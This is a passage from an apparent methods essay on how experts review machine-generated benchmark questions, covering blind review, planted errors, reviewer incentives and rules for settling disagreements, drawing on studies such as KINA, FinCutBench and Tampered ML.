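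How a rubric combines its criteria also matters, because when scores are added together, high marks on other criteria can make up for a doubtful answer key. KINA's reviewers scored each question on six criteria, including factuality, logical rigour and the plausibility of the wrong options, and the weighted sum had to meet a threshold. If each criterion is worth five points, a question with one point for factuality and full marks for everything else still scores 87%.

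*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter rule. Experts passed or failed each question on five criteria, and a question was usable only if it passed all five. This is safer for a benchmark because a wrong answer key makes an otherwise excellent question useless.

Kim, Li and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR-AIG*, tied each grade on a three-point scale to a decision to discard, revise or keep the question. This makes the grades easy to apply, but the top grade covered both questions that were ready to use and those that needed minimal edits, so the ratings can't show how many were usable as written. The paper also describes Item Factory, Duolingo's review system for an English test, which supports reviewer calibration and records editorial decisions. A benchmark builder could use such records to check whether calibration changes reviewers' verdicts.

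Practice examples can be wrong. KINA's manual for question writers presents a marine chemistry question as an excellent example. The question gives the concentration of dissolved organic carbon as 40.0 in one Antarctic water mass and 48.4 in another, and asks how much the concentration rises as the second forms. The rise from these numbers is about 8, which is one of the options, but the keyed answer is 7 because the worked explanation uses 41.0 for the first water mass. Someone may have introduced the mistake while preparing the manual, but a reviewer trained on this example would learn to accept a key that contradicts its question.

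The share of flawed items in a practice set probably matters too. As with feedback in the blood cell experiment, a set in which half the items are flawed may make reviewers stricter than a set with the same share of flawed items as the questions they will review.

### Hiding versions and comments

Blind review is meant to prevent anchoring, which experiments have measured with other kinds of machine output. KINA's two reviewers worked independently under double-blind allocation. The protocol for FinCutBench, which uses 9,000 questions about financial facts to test how recent a model's financial knowledge is, hid more information. GPT-6.1-Sol wrote some of the questions from analysts' reports, then checked them in a fresh session.

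Three experts independently reviewed a sample of these report-based questions:

- They saw first drafts and final versions in random order under neutral labels, so they couldn't assume that a revised version must be better.
- They didn't see the automated checker's comments or the settings used to generate the question.
- They read the question and options before they checked the answer and the evidence.
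- They failed a question if the evidence was insufficient, which guards against accepting whatever one can't disprove.

The reviewers' majority verdict decided whether each question passed. All 126 final questions passed, 122 of them unanimously. Fleiss' kappa was −0.011, but this statistic is not very informative when reviewers accept nearly every question.

Either excellent questions or lenient experts could produce this result. If 4.2% of the questions were flawed, as in the running example's passed pile, the sample would contain about five flawed questions. Three experts who each caught only 20% of flaws would then have a 58% chance of approving all five by majority vote. The experts also read questions from only three of the 45 months, about 4% of all the report-based questions.

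The experts also reviewed the first drafts of 42 questions, and a majority approved each one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore couldn't estimate how many flaws the automated check catches. The check had flagged one question over a date, and all three experts accepted that question both before and after the correction. Planting a dozen errors would have made the exercise much more informative.

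### Choosing before the flaw is revealed

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari et al., 2026) combined a blind judgment with an open one. Its benchmark has 1,858 pairs of proposals for machine learning experiments. In each pair, one proposal describes an experiment from a published paper, and the other is a copy into which a model has inserted a methodological flaw, such as tuning a system on the test data. The tested model must choose the sounder design.

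The reviewers had graduate-level training in machine learning. They first read both designs in random order, with the differences highlighted, and chose the sounder one or marked the comparison as unclear. They then learned which design was the original and what the intended flaw in the other was, and judged the item valid, ambiguous or invalid. "Valid" meant that the flaw was real and serious enough to make the original clearly better.

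| Choice before the reveal | Items | Valid | Ambiguous | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 123 | 114 | 9 | 0 |
| Flawed design | 73 | 46 | 14 | 13 |
| Unclear | 14 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Reviewers judged 166 of the 210 items (79%) valid. By design, the sample included many items that the best models had failed, which were less often valid. After correcting for this, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the benchmark is valid, with a 95% interval of 81% to 91%.

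The blind choice is useful because reviewers make it before the explanation can influence them. When reviewers preferred the original design in the blind choice, they later judged 93% of the items valid and none invalid. But in 46 cases, a reviewer preferred the flawed design, then read the explanation and agreed that the flaw was real and consequential. Some of these flaws were probably real but hard to see. In other cases, the explanation may have unduly influenced the reviewer.

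Each item had only one reviewer, and every reviewer saw a correct label at the reveal, so the study can't separate these possibilities. A builder could test for persuasion by sometimes swapping the labels and giving a plausible case against the original design. If reviewers often agreed with that case too, their verdicts after the reveal would be much less reliable.

The procedure is easy to adapt to ordinary test questions. The expert answers the question, sees the key and the source, and then gives a verdict. The builder keeps both the blind answer and the verdict.

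### Planted errors and random re-checks

Planted errors measure how accurate reviewers are, whereas the controls described so far are meant to make them more accurate. Without planted errors, the builder has to infer accuracy from agreement between reviewers. The EduPanel experiment used planted errors to measure accuracy. It is less clear whether they also make reviewers more careful, since in breast screening they offered no advantage over a second reader.

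A planted error has to resemble the mistakes that generators make. Ebadian and colleagues' method for inserting flaws would suit this well. A model planned a specific flaw and then made the smallest edit needed to introduce it, typically changing about 2% of the text. Further model checks rejected edits that made no real difference, that a reader couldn't detect from the item alone, or that left clues such as unnatural wording.

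Even after these checks, an estimated 14% of the items were ambiguous or invalid. Experts should therefore verify that planted errors are real before anyone uses them to judge reviewers. Otherwise, some reviewers will be marked down for accepting a sound item.

A few planted errors are enough to assess a group of reviewers but not an individual. If one reviewer catches 16 out of 20, the 95% interval for their catch rate runs from about 58% to 92%. The builder also has to remove the planted items before release.

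Random re-checks look for real flaws among items that reviewers have approved. KINA's organisers re-checked 5% to 10% of approved items, and if they found a flaw, they penalised both reviewers. They also paid a bonus to the better reviewer of each item. Jin and colleagues compared the period with these rules to an earlier one in which reviewers received a flat fee:

| | Flat fee | Bonus and re-checks |
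|---|---|---|
| Items that reviewers revised or rejected | 41% | 58% |
| Flaws that one reviewer caught and the other missed | 49% | 32% |
| Approved items that a re-check found flawed | 8.7% | 3.4% |

The middle row is loosely defined. If it covers flaws that only one of the two reviewers caught, and the reviewers missed flaws independently of each other, then each reviewer's catch rate rose from about 68% to 81%, which would be a large improvement.

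It may have had other causes, though. Jin and colleagues note that the two periods weren't randomised and that the reviewers or the submissions could have changed. The bonus and the re-checks also began together, so their effects can't be separated. The paper describes the first period as having no re-checks, so it is unclear where the 8.7% comes from. Even so, most benchmark builders provide less evidence than this.

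### When careless approval stops paying

Suppose a reviewer can either read an item carefully or approve it unread. Careful reading takes an extra k in time and effort and catches a share c of flaws. The organisers re-check a share a of approved items and recognise a flaw with probability d. A share u of the items is flawed, and the other reviewer catches a share c₂ of those flaws.

An item reaches the approved pile only if both reviewers accept it. If misses are independent, careful reading lowers the expected fine by a × d × u × c × (1 − c₂) times the fine F. Careless approval is unprofitable when:

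F > k / [a × d × u × c × (1 − c₂)]

The table shows the minimum fine if careful reading costs $5, the organisers re-check 10% of approved items, and both c and d are 80%:

| Flawed share of the items | Other reviewer approves everything | Other reviewer catches 80% of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $130 | $650 |
| 20% | $390 | $1,950 |
| 4.2% | $1,850 | $9,250 |

If the organisers re-check only 5%, every figure doubles.

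KINA is probably closest to the top row, since reviewers revised or rejected 58% of its items in the later period. Jin and colleagues don't give the size of their penalty, but they spent about $100,000 on the benchmark, or $111 per released question, so losing the fee for one item would be far too small a deterrent. They also permanently removed reviewers who were consistently careless and withheld their pay. A reviewer owed $30 for each of 100 items has $3,000 to lose, though a new reviewer has almost nothing to lose.

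The right-hand column shows a weakness of joint penalties. A careless reviewer is less likely to be penalized with a careful partner than with a careless one, because the careful partner catches most of the flaws before a re-check can find them. The bottom row is a particular problem for two-stage pipelines, because a good filter leaves few flaws for a re-check to find.

Planted errors avoid both problems. If a share h of items contains a planted error and each reviewer pays only for their own misses, the condition is F > k / (h × c). With planted errors in 5% of items, a $125 fine is enough, regardless of how good the filter or the other reviewer is.

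Any fine large enough to deter carelessness would also cost a careful reviewer who still misses 20% of flaws at least $1.25 per item on average, so the builder would have to raise the basic fee. Reviewers can also avoid fines by rejecting anything doubtful, because re-checks cover only approved items. The builder should therefore re-check some rejections too. KINA let question writers appeal with new academic evidence, but nobody has the same reason to defend a machine-written question.

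A bonus rewards careful reading directly. Jin and colleagues show that the bonus must exceed the extra cost of careful reading divided by the smallest increase in the chance of winning that careful reading brings. If careful reading costs $5 and raises that chance by at least 25 percentage points, the bonus must be more than $20. The winner's score must also meet a minimum, so that the bonus isn't guaranteed to go to one of two careless reviewers. If careful reading also protects future work, a smaller bonus is enough.

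The proof assumes that organisers can score the quality of each review, even if imperfectly. In KINA's workflow, however, the score seems to be the sum of the marks the reviewer gave the item. If so, the bonus went to the more generous reviewer, which would reward the leniency it was meant to prevent.

### Settling disagreements

Hard questions are the ones on which good reviewers are most likely to disagree, so the rule for settling disputes affects how difficult the benchmark ends up. Suppose each reviewer independently accepts 97% of easy valid questions, 60% of hard valid ones and 20% of flawed ones:

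| Rule | Easy valid questions kept | Hard valid questions kept | Flawed questions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | 99.7% | 65% | 10% |
| Two reviewers discuss disagreements | 98% | 72% | 12% |
| A senior third reviewer settles disagreements | 99.9% | 74% | 7% |
| Discard unless both reviewers accept | 94% | 36% | 4% |

The second row assumes that the reviewer who is right wins 75% of discussions. The third assumes that the senior reviewer accepts 99% of easy valid questions, 80% of hard valid ones and 10% of flawed ones.

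Discarding disputed questions leaves the fewest flaws but loses nearly two thirds of the hard valid ones. If 20% of the valid questions were hard to begin with, only 9% would be hard afterwards. TSNBench removed questions on which its experts reached no consensus, which may have had a similar effect. In Tampered ML, keeping only the items on which the blind reviewer chose the original would have discarded 52 of the 166 that reviewers finally judged valid.

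A majority vote follows most experts even when they are wrong, so it tends to reject valid questions they misjudge and miss flaws they overlook. It also ignores the experts' reasons, so two experts who haven't found the decisive source can outvote one who has.

When reviewers disagree, discussion lets an expert show the others a relevant source, but it can also let the more senior or more confident person win. If who wins is unrelated to who is right, discussion keeps exactly the same share of valid questions, and the same share of flawed ones, as a single reviewer would. The builder should therefore require anyone who changes their mind to record the evidence that persuaded them.

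A senior third reviewer is worth adding if that person can judge the disputed question better than the first two or has more time for it. If the third reviewer is only as able as the others, the result is the same as a majority vote of three, but it takes fewer readings because the third person sees only disputed items. KINA's reviewers sent borderline cases to a core committee. In subjects as narrow as KINA's, a senior person from a neighbouring field may know less than the two reviewers who disagree.

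Under any of these rules, the outcome also depends on how much evidence a question needs to pass. FinCutBench fails a question if the evidence is insufficient. This suits questions generated from a document, because the document should contain the evidence. The same rule could reject valid questions in a benchmark like Humanity's Last Exam, where the supporting source may be hard to find.

Reviewers' confidence can help the builder decide which items to check again. In Tampered ML, 90% of items were valid when the reviewer was highly confident in the blind choice, compared with 46% when confidence was low. Getting a second opinion on low-confidence items is therefore better than deleting them, since nearly half were valid. The builder can also publish unresolved questions as a separate set, as HLE-Verified did with 689 questions. Specialists can then return to them, and meanwhile they don't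 affect the main score.

### What a pipeline report should contain

| What to report | What readers can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Items generated, discarded by the filter, accepted unread, sent to experts and released | Where the pipeline lost items |
| Flaws found in random samples of passed items, and good items found in random samples of flagged ones | How many flaws the filter missed and how many good items it wasted |
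| Released items that no expert read | What "expert-reviewed" means for this benchmark |
| The full table of independent verdicts before adjudication, and how each dispute was settled | How often experts agreed on rejections, and what happened to hard questions |
| Planted errors inserted and caught | The experts' catch rate |
| Reviewer hours at each stage | How much checking an expert could have done per item |
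| Edits to wording, options and keys, and whether edited items went through review again | How much of the benchmark is the generator's work, and whether anyone checked the changes |
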